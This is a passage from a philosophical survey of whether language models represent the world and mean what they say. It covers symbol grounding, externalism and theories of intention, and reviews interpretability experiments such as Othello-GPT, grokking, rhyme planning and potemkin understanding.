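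The harder problem is that pretraining measures only how well a network predicts the next token. Someone who denies that this can produce representations of the world might point out that a network gets the same reward for predicting "Baker Street" in a story about Sherlock Holmes as for predicting "Downing Street" in a news report about the prime minister, even though Holmes is fictional. And if every atlas put a river in the wrong place, training would favour a network that repeated the mistake over one that placed the river correctly. On this view, training gives internal states the function of tracking text, and any match with the world is a side effect, just as the heart's thumping is a side effect of pumping blood.

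Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world could be a means of predicting words. A network that has to predict the next word of a physics textbook would benefit from understanding some physics. Evolution supports their reasoning, since the frog's visual state helped its ancestors leave descendants by helping them find food. An intermediate step can therefore have a function. If a network predicts a traveller's next sentence using a state that matches the course of the Danube, the river helps to explain why the prediction succeeds, because it determined both where the traveller went and what earlier travellers wrote.

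In principle, a state can acquire the function of tracking the world because this helps the network predict words. But pretraining rewards a match with the world only where writers describe it accurately, as the examples of Holmes and the faulty atlases show. A state that tracks what writers describe would explain the network's success with both fact and fiction. Pretraining therefore leaves it unclear whether a state is about the Danube or about the Danube as people describe it, much as evolution leaves it unclear whether the frog's state is about food or about small, dark, moving things.

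Further training can make it clearer what an internal state is about. If engineers reward a model for writing code that runs, a state that misrepresents the contents of a file will lead to failure, because success depends on the file itself and not on what people have written about such files. Human ratings help less, because people also reward false answers they believe.

### Three machines compared

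The table applies the four kinds of theory to a thermostat, a language model trained only on text, and a robot with a camera. The robot learned to pick up cups because a program rewarded it whenever it lifted one.

| Theory | Thermostat | Text-only language model | Robot trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Carries information about the room's temperature while it works properly | Carries little on Dretske's strict definition, but much on the looser one | Carries information about cups on the looser definition; on the strict one, only if nothing else looks the same to the camera |
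| **Asymmetric dependence** | About the temperature of its metal strip, not of the room | About words, or no clear answer | No clear answer, because patterns of light cause the same difficulty as they do for people |
| **Teleosemantics** | Only derived content, because its function comes from its designers | About what writers describe, and sometimes about the world as well | About cups, or about things that look like cups |
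| **Structural correspondence** | A very simple case: the bend of the strip matches the temperature, and the thermostat uses the match | Possible, if its success depends on a match with the world and not only with text | Yes, if it learned a map of its surroundings and uses it to reach the cups |

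## Whether a language model's words mean anything

Theories of mental content apply to a machine's internal states, but whether the sentences it produces mean anything is a separate question. When a chatbot prints "The Danube flows into the Black Sea", it may have made a true claim about a river, or it may only have produced marks that readers can treat as a claim.

A system's internal states can have content even if its output has no meaning. As Mallory (2023) notes in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, someone can accept that parrots' brains represent things and still deny that their speech means anything. Conversely, a photocopy of a letter means what the letter means, although nothing inside the photocopier is about anything. A model's words could likewise mean something even if the model understood nothing.

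### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words. A person who already spoke English might eventually decipher the language, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, because they would know what people tend to write about. Someone with no first language would keep looking up words without ever learning what any of them meant.

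*Grounding* is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it stands for, beyond its relations to other symbols. Harnad's argument that computers lack it, the *symbol grounding problem*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A symbolic program handles symbols only by their shapes and their relations to other symbols.
2. Those relations lead only to more symbols, never to the things the symbols stand for.
3. A person's words mean something to that person, whereas the words in a book mean nothing to the book.
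4. So at least some of a person's symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols.

Harnad thought the senses provide the missing connection. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he proposed that the mind first forms "iconic" representations, which resemble what reaches the senses, and then reduces them to "categorical" ones, which keep only what is needed to identify a kind of thing. These representations ground a basic stock of words, which people can combine to build the rest. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

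Most words therefore need only indirect grounding. Harnad (2024) applies this distinction between direct and indirect grounding to chatbots in *Language Writ Large*. A person who learns "zebra" from a description already has grounded words for horses and stripes, but a model trained only on text has no grounded words of its own, so any grounding would have to come from the people who wrote the text.

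*Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) dismisses Harnad's symbol grounding problem as ill-posed, because the problem presupposes that thinking consists of manipulating ready-made symbols. Language models work with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Using vectors doesn't obviously solve the problem, since a vector's relations to other vectors, like a symbol's relations to other symbols, don't connect it to a zebra. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Mollo and Millière argue that networks face their own version of Harnad's problem.

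### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar worry about language models in 2020. In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

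The octopus can keep up small talk. When A describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it can reply with the kind of praise B used to send. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are and can't help.

Bender and Koller's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An expression's meaning is its relation to a *communicative intention*, which is whatever a speaker wants to get across.
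2. These intentions are about things outside language, such as bears.
3. Training text contains only the forms of expressions.
4. A learner can't work out from forms alone how they relate to anything outside language.
5. So a model trained only on text can't learn what expressions mean.

The octopus example is meant to support the fourth premise, but the octopus had read only two people's messages. A current chatbot has learned from a great deal of writing about bears and sticks, and can give A sensible advice. Bender and Koller could reply that A makes sense of this advice and the chatbot still means nothing by it. That position is consistent, but it makes the bear example irrelevant. If giving good advice wouldn't show that the octopus had learned meanings, its failure to do so might show only that it had read too little.

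### What a learner can recover from text

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) also denies that a model must be ignorant of meanings because it was trained on forms. Statisticians often use data to find *latent variables*, which affect the data but don't appear in it. For example, someone who had only the daily attendance figures for twenty outdoor swimming pools might notice that they rise and fall together, and infer a common cause without having any temperature data.

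Meanings affect which words people write, so a network might recover meanings from text. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that the step from "man" to "woman" in a network's word vectors was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", although nobody had labelled any word as male or female. Later researchers used probes on a model called BERT and found information about words' parts of speech and about which words refer to the same thing.

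These findings refute the claim that text contains no trace of meaning, but they don't show that a network can connect words to things. The person with the attendance figures knows that something varies from day to day, but nothing in the figures identifies it as heat. Similarly, Grindrod considers the objection that a model could learn that no queen is a king without access to the fact that "queen" applies to certain women.

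Engineers can give a model more than text. In 2023 Google DeepMind described RT-2, which was trained on text, images and the movements of a robot arm. When asked to pick up the extinct animal, the robot picked up a toy dinosaur from among several objects. It had connected a description to an object and acted on it, which is much closer to what Harnad wanted. Many chatbots now accept pictures too, so an argument limited to text-only models no longer applies to them.

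Mollo and Millière distinguish several kinds of grounding and argue that the vector grounding problem concerns *referential* grounding, which is what makes a state about a particular thing. They think images and a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. As Grindrod explains, they combine two theories of mental content, so that a state needs both an informational link to the thing it is about and a function that involves the world. Text can supply the link. They think a model can get the right kind of function when human raters reward it for true answers, and perhaps also from examples in a prompt or from learning the rules of a game.

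Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively small amount of extra training could determine whether a model's words have meaning, since pretraining is what makes the models so impressive. But pretraining could make a model impressive without giving its words meaning. Similarly, signing a contract makes it binding without improving its terms. His objection is also weaker now that developers use much more reinforcement learning.

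In a 2023 lecture, *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers argued that there could be a "pure thinker", a being with no senses that could still think, for instance about mathematics. Avicenna proposed a similar idea in the eleventh century. He imagined a man who comes into existence floating in the air, with no sensations, and who would still know that he existed. If Chalmers is right, a lack of senses doesn't by itself prevent a language model from thinking, though it might prevent it from having some concepts, such as red. His argument doesn't show that any actual model is a pure thinker.

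### Ants, elms and Twin Earth

Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a picture of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and hasn't drawn him. Mandelkern and Linzen adapt the example in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). In their version, some ants leave a trail that resembles the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Meanwhile a student called Luke, who has just read this sentence in a short article, texts it to a friend.

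The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke has still made a claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants have made no claim. Luke's knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference, since the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

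This is an example of *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Putnam's best-known argument for it concerns Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets believed the same things about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, the claim is false, because "beech" refers to whatever tree experts use it for.

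Mandelkern and Linzen think this exposes a mistake in the argument from form. A model learns from words that people have already used to refer to things, and this history could fix what the words refer to even if the model has no access to it. Whether a model's words do refer depends on whether the model belongs to the relevant community. Mandelkern and Linzen find the usual reasons for excluding it unconvincing, but they don't claim to have proved that its words refer.

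The examples support externalism about knowledge better than they support the case for models. Luke and the person who confuses elms with beeches know very little, but both presumably mean to use words as other people do, so the examples leave open whether anything with no intentions at all could use a word to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen respond that any intention required must be very slight, since most speakers couldn't describe it, and that it is unclear whether models lack it.

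Philosophers who think a model's words refer also disagree about how. Steffen Koch argues that a model inherits the reference of names from the texts it learned from. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, which doesn't depend on what the books mean. It proposes instead that ChatGPT's words have meaning because its designers built it to give true answers, much as a thermostat's display can be correct because engineers designed it to show the temperature. The comparison with counting seems unfair, since counting "and" doesn't produce new sentences that use the word appropriately. But the proposal about designers gives another way a model's words could have meaning without the model having intentions.

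### Words that survive because they are useful

Grindrod argues that philosophers should apply theories of language, rather than theories of mind, to a model's output. He starts with Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. The producers of the name "Aristotle" knew the man and could add to what people associated with his name. Everyone alive today is a consumer, and can use the name only because of the producers. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops this condition.

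He also draws on Millikan, who extends teleosemantics from minds to words. She argues that a word survives because speakers and hearers both benefit when hearers respond to it in a certain way. If people had never gained anything by warning one another with the word "fire", they would have stopped using it. A new use of the word has its meaning because it belongs to this history, and the speaker need not have any particular thought at the time.

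The ant's trail resembles a sentence only by coincidence, so it isn't part of any word's history. Grindrod argues that a model's output is part of such a history, because the model has learned when people use each word, and they use it then partly because of its function. He contrasts the model with a simple program that picks each word by looking only at the one before. That program learns so little about why people use words that the words' functions don't explain its choices.

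A parrot's "hello" also has a history, since the parrot copied it from people greeting one another. But a parrot may squawk it at an empty room, while a chatbot usually produces it at the start of a conversation. This difference makes Grindrod's account more plausible, though he admits that a model reproduces words for their functions in a "quite particular, non-human way". Someone who thinks a word has meaning only when its user wants to communicate something will not accept this as enough for meaning.

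### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend that view. Their argument has two premises:

1. A model's outputs can have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intentions.
2. Language models can't plausibly have the right kinds of intentions.

It follows that language models' outputs have no literal meaning. In support of the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point to ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is sports equipment and would naturally take her to mean that, but most people would judge her statement false. Her intention seems to settle what "bat" means, even against the evidence her listeners have.

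More generally, they argue that something must connect a speaker to one set of conventions, because any string of letters could mean many things in different possible languages, and even within English "boot" can mean footwear or part of a car. The intention they require need not be a conscious plan. Sita has an *implicit* intention if her concept of the animal explains why she uses the word.

The argument from ambiguity is strong for cases like Sita's, but it may not apply to all uses of language. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. A bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", and the name refers to whichever man the bank's records link it to, although no employee had either man in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the bank's staff set up the system with suitable intentions. But then the intentions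 needn't belong to the system that produces the message, and a chatbot's designers and users have intentions too.

Grindrod also mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what happens later in a conversation can help determine what an ambiguous word referred to. If a user asks which mammals can fly and the model answers "bats", the question already seems to establish that the word refers to the animals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny this. They think there is no fact about what "bat" means in such an answer, only an interpretation that is useful to the reader. This is a serious drawback of their view, because it implies that a chatbot's answer about flying mammals is never literally true or false.

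They support the second premise by arguing that a model represents "bat" with the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment, so nothing inside the model could settle which is meant. The model does start with the same vector for both, but as Grindrod explains, attention then changes each word's vector according to the words around it. The vector for "bat" in a sentence about caves can therefore differ from the one in a sentence about cricket, and the difference can affect what the model writes next.

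Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so it has no way of knowing that its vectors stand for language. A similar argument would apply to brains, since a single neuron can't distinguish signals that began in the eye from signals that began in the ear. They also stress that training rewards a model only for predicting tokens. Concluding from this that the model can do nothing else would be the redescription fallacy. Their arguments show that a model needn't have communicative intentions to produce fluent text, but not that it can't have them. Finding out whether it does requires experiments on models.

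People learn from language models' outputs, which may seem puzzling if the outputs are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that readers give the outputs an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. Mallory similarly compares using a chatbot to a game of make-believe. Pretense can convey facts, as when someone learns where Crotone is by hearing that it lies on the arch of the Italian boot, although Italy isn't a boot. This explains how meaningless text could be useful, but people could also learn from meaningful text, so the fact that they learn from the outputs doesn't support either side.

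### Libraries and a new name

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks of language models as a cultural technology that passes on what people have written, as a library or a printing press does. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) develops this idea into a view called *bibliotechnism*. On this view, models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and any meaning in their output derives from meaning in the text people wrote.

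Models write sentences that nobody has written before, which seems to be a problem for this view. Lederman and Mahowald respond by imagining a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false but meaningful, because the name comes from people who used it to refer to Plato, and the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence. If a program that picked words at random happened to produce the same sentence, each word would have a meaning, but the sentence as a whole would not, because nothing in the process would have connected the words.

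Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a language model preserves a broader property than one sentence's structure, which they call intelligibility. A model trained on text that people can understand produces more such text, while one trained on gibberish produces gibberish. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if English words had completely different meanings but occurred in the same patterns, the model would learn exactly the same connections. This is true, but both the training text and the model's output would still be intelligible to speakers of that other language. A photocopier would also make the same marks in either case, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning.

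New names are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre. But nobody had used it for him, so the name can't have inherited this reference from the training text. In a second version of the task, the model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts. The parts don't exist until the model draws them, so no earlier writer could have referred to them.

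A defender of bibliotechnism might try to find the missing intention in one of four groups of people, but Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for each:

- **The raters who gave feedback in training.** Models without such feedback also produce text that seems meaningful, and could probably do the task well enough.
- **The designers.** One team might build a model as a chatbot and another build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first model's names referred to anything.
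- **The user.** A program that generates random prompts could produce the same request by chance, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
- **The reader.** If a reader's interpretation were enough, words that the wind blew into the sand would have meaning too. A more careful version of this idea might avoid the problem, and Lederman and Mahowald consider it the most promising of the four.

The problem disappears if the model has intentions of its own. On the standard theory, due to the philosopher Saul Kripke, people introduce a name by intending to use it for a particular thing, and GPT-4 could have done the same with Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald therefore take new names as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They connect this with *interpretationism*, the view that a system has such states if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour,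 where a good explanation is accurate, covers many situations and is easy to use. They stress that having these states doesn't require consciousness or much intelligence, since on many views even fish have beliefs and desires.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether the new name refers to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with a bibliotechnist who accepts that most of a model's text has meaning but denies that its invented names do. The details of the example give this response some support. Louis de Saint-Just also belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and was guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. GPT-4 might have settled on Robespierre before it wrote the new name, or it might have added one plausible detail after another without choosing anyone.

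An interpretationist could look for a difference in the model's behaviour, for instance by asking many more questions about Marion Starlight and checking whether the answers consistently fit Robespierre. Consistent answers might not satisfy a *representationalist*, who holds that beliefs and desires are internal representations with particular causal roles. To show that GPT-4 intended to refer to Robespierre, a representationalist would look for a state inside the model that stood for Robespierre and caused the model to write the description.

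## Tests of understanding in language models

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, so an experiment can only test a model against a particular standard. The least demanding of the three common standards requires reliable performance on new cases, which the system can't answer from memory. A stricter one requires a *world model*, an internal structure that mirrors how some part of the world works and that the system uses to predict it. The strictest requires a grasp of why something is so.

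A harbour worker might predict high water on any future date by extending a pattern in old tide tables. If she also tracked the depth at each mooring, she could work out which boats would be aground at noon, even though the tables don't list this. But to say how the tides would change if the moon were closer, she would need to know that the moon's gravity causes them.

According to the memorisation objection, language models do well on tests because they have stored the answers. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", meaning that it strings words together according to how they tend to combine in its training text, without reference to what they mean. Such a model could still produce sentences that nobody had written before. New and correct answers therefore count against the memorisation objection, but to test the "stochastic parrot"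 claim, researchers also have to find out how a model produces its answers.

### Probes and interventions

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, connect understanding to structures that researchers have found inside networks. They take understanding something to mean seeing how its parts are connected. On their account, a model has *conceptual* understanding if a single internal state responds to many descriptions of the same thing. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding if it links such states to represent facts and can update them, which is close to having a world model. It has *principled* understanding, their version of grasping why, if it replaces a list of memorised facts with one compact procedure that generates them.

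At each layer, a network's activity is a vector, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Many researchers think that a concept usually corresponds to a direction in this space, which they call a *feature*. They look for such a direction with a linear probe. They train it on examples of the network's activity, x, labelled by whether the concept was present in the input. Training sets a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, and the probe classifies the concept as present whenever w·x + b is above zero. Researchers then test the probe on new examples.

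The network may not use the information a probe finds. Researchers therefore also carry out *interventions*, in which they change the activity the probe reads and check whether the output changes as expected.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Only that bridge activated it most strongly, so it wasn't a general feature for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by describing itself as the bridge. They had found the feature with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents the model's activity using only a few active units at a time. Researchers still dispute how reliably sparse autoencoders find the features a model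 uses, but the intervention shows that this feature affected the model's answers.

However, the effect was crude, and anything that pushed the model towards the topic of the bridge might have produced it. In a better test, researchers would change one fact represented in the model and predict exactly which answers should change.

### A network that tracks a board

In the classic test of this kind, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a very small network on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore gives the location of every disc but not its current colour, which may have changed several times.

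Li and colleagues generated 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from only the names of the squares played, such as "E3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. In new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They also trained a version without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This version chose an illegal move in only 0.02% of the unfamiliar positions, so it can't simply have memorised games.

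They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, while probes that were small neural networks had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. On an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, the same kind of neural network probe had an error rate of about 26%. The low error rate therefore evidently depended on information about the board that training had added, and not only on the probe's own ability to work out the board from traces of the moves.

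To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activity until the probe read one square differently, such as black instead of white. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 mistakes on average, compared with the 2.68 expected if the intervention had had no effect. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could reach, and the average was 0.06 instead of 2.59. These boards can't have appeared in the network's training data, so its success is good evidence that it works out legal moves from a representation of the board.

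The linear probes had failed because they classified discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues classified them as the player's own or the opponent's. Beckmann and Queloz report that linear probes could then read the whole board almost perfectly. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

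These experiments refute the claim that a network trained to predict the next token can learn only which tokens tend to follow which. They don't show that a chatbot has a similar model of the world outside the game, which has no fixed set of squares and no complete record of moves. Nanda and colleagues also found that Othello-GPT seemed to use its model of the board less towards the end of a game, perhaps because simple rules of thumb were enough when few squares were left.

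### From memorising to calculating

In another experiment from 2023, which Beckmann and Queloz describe in detail, Nanda and a different group of colleagues studied a network as it went from memorising answers to calculating them. The task was addition modulo 113, in which the numbers start again at 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113, or 13. The researchers trained a single-layer network on some of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the others for testing.

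The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

Inside the network, Nanda and colleagues found a method based on angles. The network represented each number as a fraction of a full turn, and combined two numbers with formulas from trigonometry such as

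cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

Turning past a full circle leads back to the start, so the method needs no separate step for subtracting 113. The network then gave each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where a and b are the numbers to be added and the sum runs over several values of k. For 55 + 71, the correct answer of 13 makes a + b − c equal to 113, so every cosine reaches its maximum of 1. If k were only 1, the wrong answer 12 would score 0.998, which is almost as good. But if k is 40, 12 scores −0.61. By combining five such frequencies, the network made the right answer stand out.

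The researchers had also penalised the network for strong connections, which favours compact methods over long lists. They disabled different parts of the network at different stages of training and found that the method based on angles formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised sums. Accuracy on new sums jumped only later, as the penalty removed what the network had memorised.

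So a network can stop relying on memorised examples even though it receives only examples. Beckmann and Queloz also argue that this network meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because a single principle unifies thousands of facts. But a pocket calculator also gets every sum right by a compact method, and hardly anyone thinks it grasps why the answers are correct. The network acquired its method through training, whereas engineers built the calculator's method into it. Still, the network can't adapt its method to a clock with 90 hours, as someone who grasped why the method worked could.

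It is also unclear how much of this carries over to large models. Some studies suggest that they too add numbers by combining several frequencies. But Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues described the arithmetic of the models they studied as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that each help with some sums.

### Planning a rhyme

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model, which produces one token at a time, prepares for anything beyond the next word. They studied rhyming couplets by Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". It might have started the second line with no ending planned and found a rhyme only when it needed one.

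The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model wrote the first word of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though this didn't rhyme. The chosen ending therefore influenced the words that came before it.

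This result is evidence that a model trained on next-token prediction can look ahead. It is limited to a few words of verse. Whether such a plan resembles an intention depends on what a goal is.

### Street maps from taxi rides

A network can also perform well but have, or seem to have, a poor model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Given two intersections, the networks found valid routes, usually the shortest ones. But the street maps that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' output bore little resemblance to Manhattan.

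A network can find valid routes without an accurate map because it needs only one legal turn at each step and doesn't have to distinguish all the legal turns from the illegal ones. Suppose two routes end at different intersections, and drivers may turn left at only one of them. A network with an accurate map should give a left turn a reasonable probability after the route where it is legal and almost none after the other. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes a measure of how often a network puts the probability above 0.01 after the first route and below 0.01 after the second.

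For a while, the taxi experiment was among the best evidence that networks can succeed without a coherent world model. Then *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined the internals of one of the networks, which had been trained on random walks through the streets. The network contained a highly faithful map of the intersections and the streets between them, and interventions showed that it used this map to navigate. Its errors came from the mechanisms that tracked its position on the map and guided it from there.

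Researchers therefore can't infer from a network's mistakes alone that it lacks a world model. The new analysis doesn't establish that networks trained on the shortest routes also have an accurate map. It also weakens the link between having a world model and understanding, since this network had a world model and still made mistakes that suggested it didn't.

### Kepler's orbits and Newton's law

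In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r². Under this law, the force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls to a quarter when the distance between them doubles. The law also applies to falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not describe.

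Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network could learn Newtonian mechanics from planetary orbits. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. In new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it further on a small number of correct forces and asked it to predict others, which should have been easy if it had learned Newtonian mechanics.

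The network predicted the forces poorly. The researchers ran its predictions for five samples of solar systems through a program that searches for a simple formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for each sample, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a single mass and not on distance. A simple comparison method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples.

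The team ran a related test on Othello. Players can reach the same board by making the same moves in a different order, so a network that represents games by their boards should treat those games alike when it learns a new task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708. The trained network still seems to have learned something useful about the board. When the researchers trained both networks to judge which colour had more discs, the one already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time and the other 75%.

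A network's failure to find Newton's law may depend on how engineers set up the training. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) used a simplified version of the orbit task and changed how the network handled coordinates. With a long record of past positions, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When it could use only the last two positions, it learned a Newtonian model instead. Two positions are enough for Newton's law because together they give the planet's location and velocity, and the force then determines where it goes next:

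next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A network trained to predict orbits can learn Newton's law, but it helps if the engineers know in advance how much of the past the law requires and limit the input to that. When the network was given more of the past, it learned a less explanatory method that still predicted well.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and ten numbers, which were the forces at ten of those positions, and asked it to fill in the rest. They didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise Newton's law in unfamiliar data. The results were mostly poor for all five solar systems tested. Being able to state the law is evidently not enough to recognise it in this way, but the test was too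 small to support a general conclusion, and later models may do better.

### Defining a concept without applying it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that it is unsafe to assume a language model can use a concept because it can explain it, as a teacher usually would with a student. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem that used it, and then correctly judged that its own words didn't rhyme.

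Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams can test people's understanding of a concept because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways, all of which a few well-chosen questions can rule out. They call such a set of questions a *keystone*. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would, they may answer every keystone question correctly and still not understand the concept. The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

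"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to recognise examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, to produce examples, and to edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The models failed 40% of the time both when producing examples and when editing them. When recognising examples, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing, because a guess would be wrong half the time.

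In a second test, a model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, and graded the answers. Its grade differed from the expected one in about 31% of cases, which is a rate of 0.62 on the same kind of scale. Mancoridis and colleagues consider this rate a lower bound because a model might also approve its own wrong answers.

These results are strong evidence that a model can define a concept well without being able to use it. They are weaker evidence that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't. The researchers gave examples of mistakes they thought no competent person would make, but didn't report how often people who could define the concepts failed the same tasks. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to notice it in a friend's story.

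All of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Models that reason step by step did not consistently do better in the study. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons this way, was no better overall than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. When judging whether its own examples fitted a concept, o3-mini contradicted itself far less often than GPT-4o, with a score of 0.03 against 0.64, but it did worse than GPT-4o in the test with self-written questions.

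### What success in mathematics settles

Mathematics is a good test of the memorisation objection, because people can set problems that have no published solutions. As early as July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scored 35 points out of 42. The competition's markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its model's. The problems were new and each required a proof several steps long, so a model couldn't have solved them by repeating stored answers.

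It is hard to see how a stochastic parrot could write valid proofs if it relied only on which words tend to go together. One false step ruins a proof, and false steps often look just like valid ones, so the model must keep track of what it has assumed and what follows from those assumptions.

But mathematics is also the subject in which one can get furthest by manipulating symbols without knowing what they stand for. The device that derived R from P→Q, Q→R and P produced a valid proof by comparing the shapes of symbols. Searle and Bender could both accept that a program solves olympiad problems, or much harder ones, and still deny that it understands them.

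A correct proof also doesn't show that a model grasps why a theorem is true. Some proofs only check every case, while others reveal what the result depends on. A student who grasps the reason can usually tell which assumptions the theorem needs and what would go wrong without them. Researchers could test a model for this by changing one assumption at a time and asking it whether the theorem still holds.

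## What it takes to have a goal

Whether a thermostat or a theorem-proving program has a goal depends on what a goal is. On the least demanding view, a system has a goal if it corrects its own errors. On other views, assuming that the system has an aim must be the best way to predict its behaviour, or the system must represent a target and choose how to reach it, or it must have learned from the results of its actions. Some philosophers add that it must be alive or able to feel.

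### Feedback towards a set point

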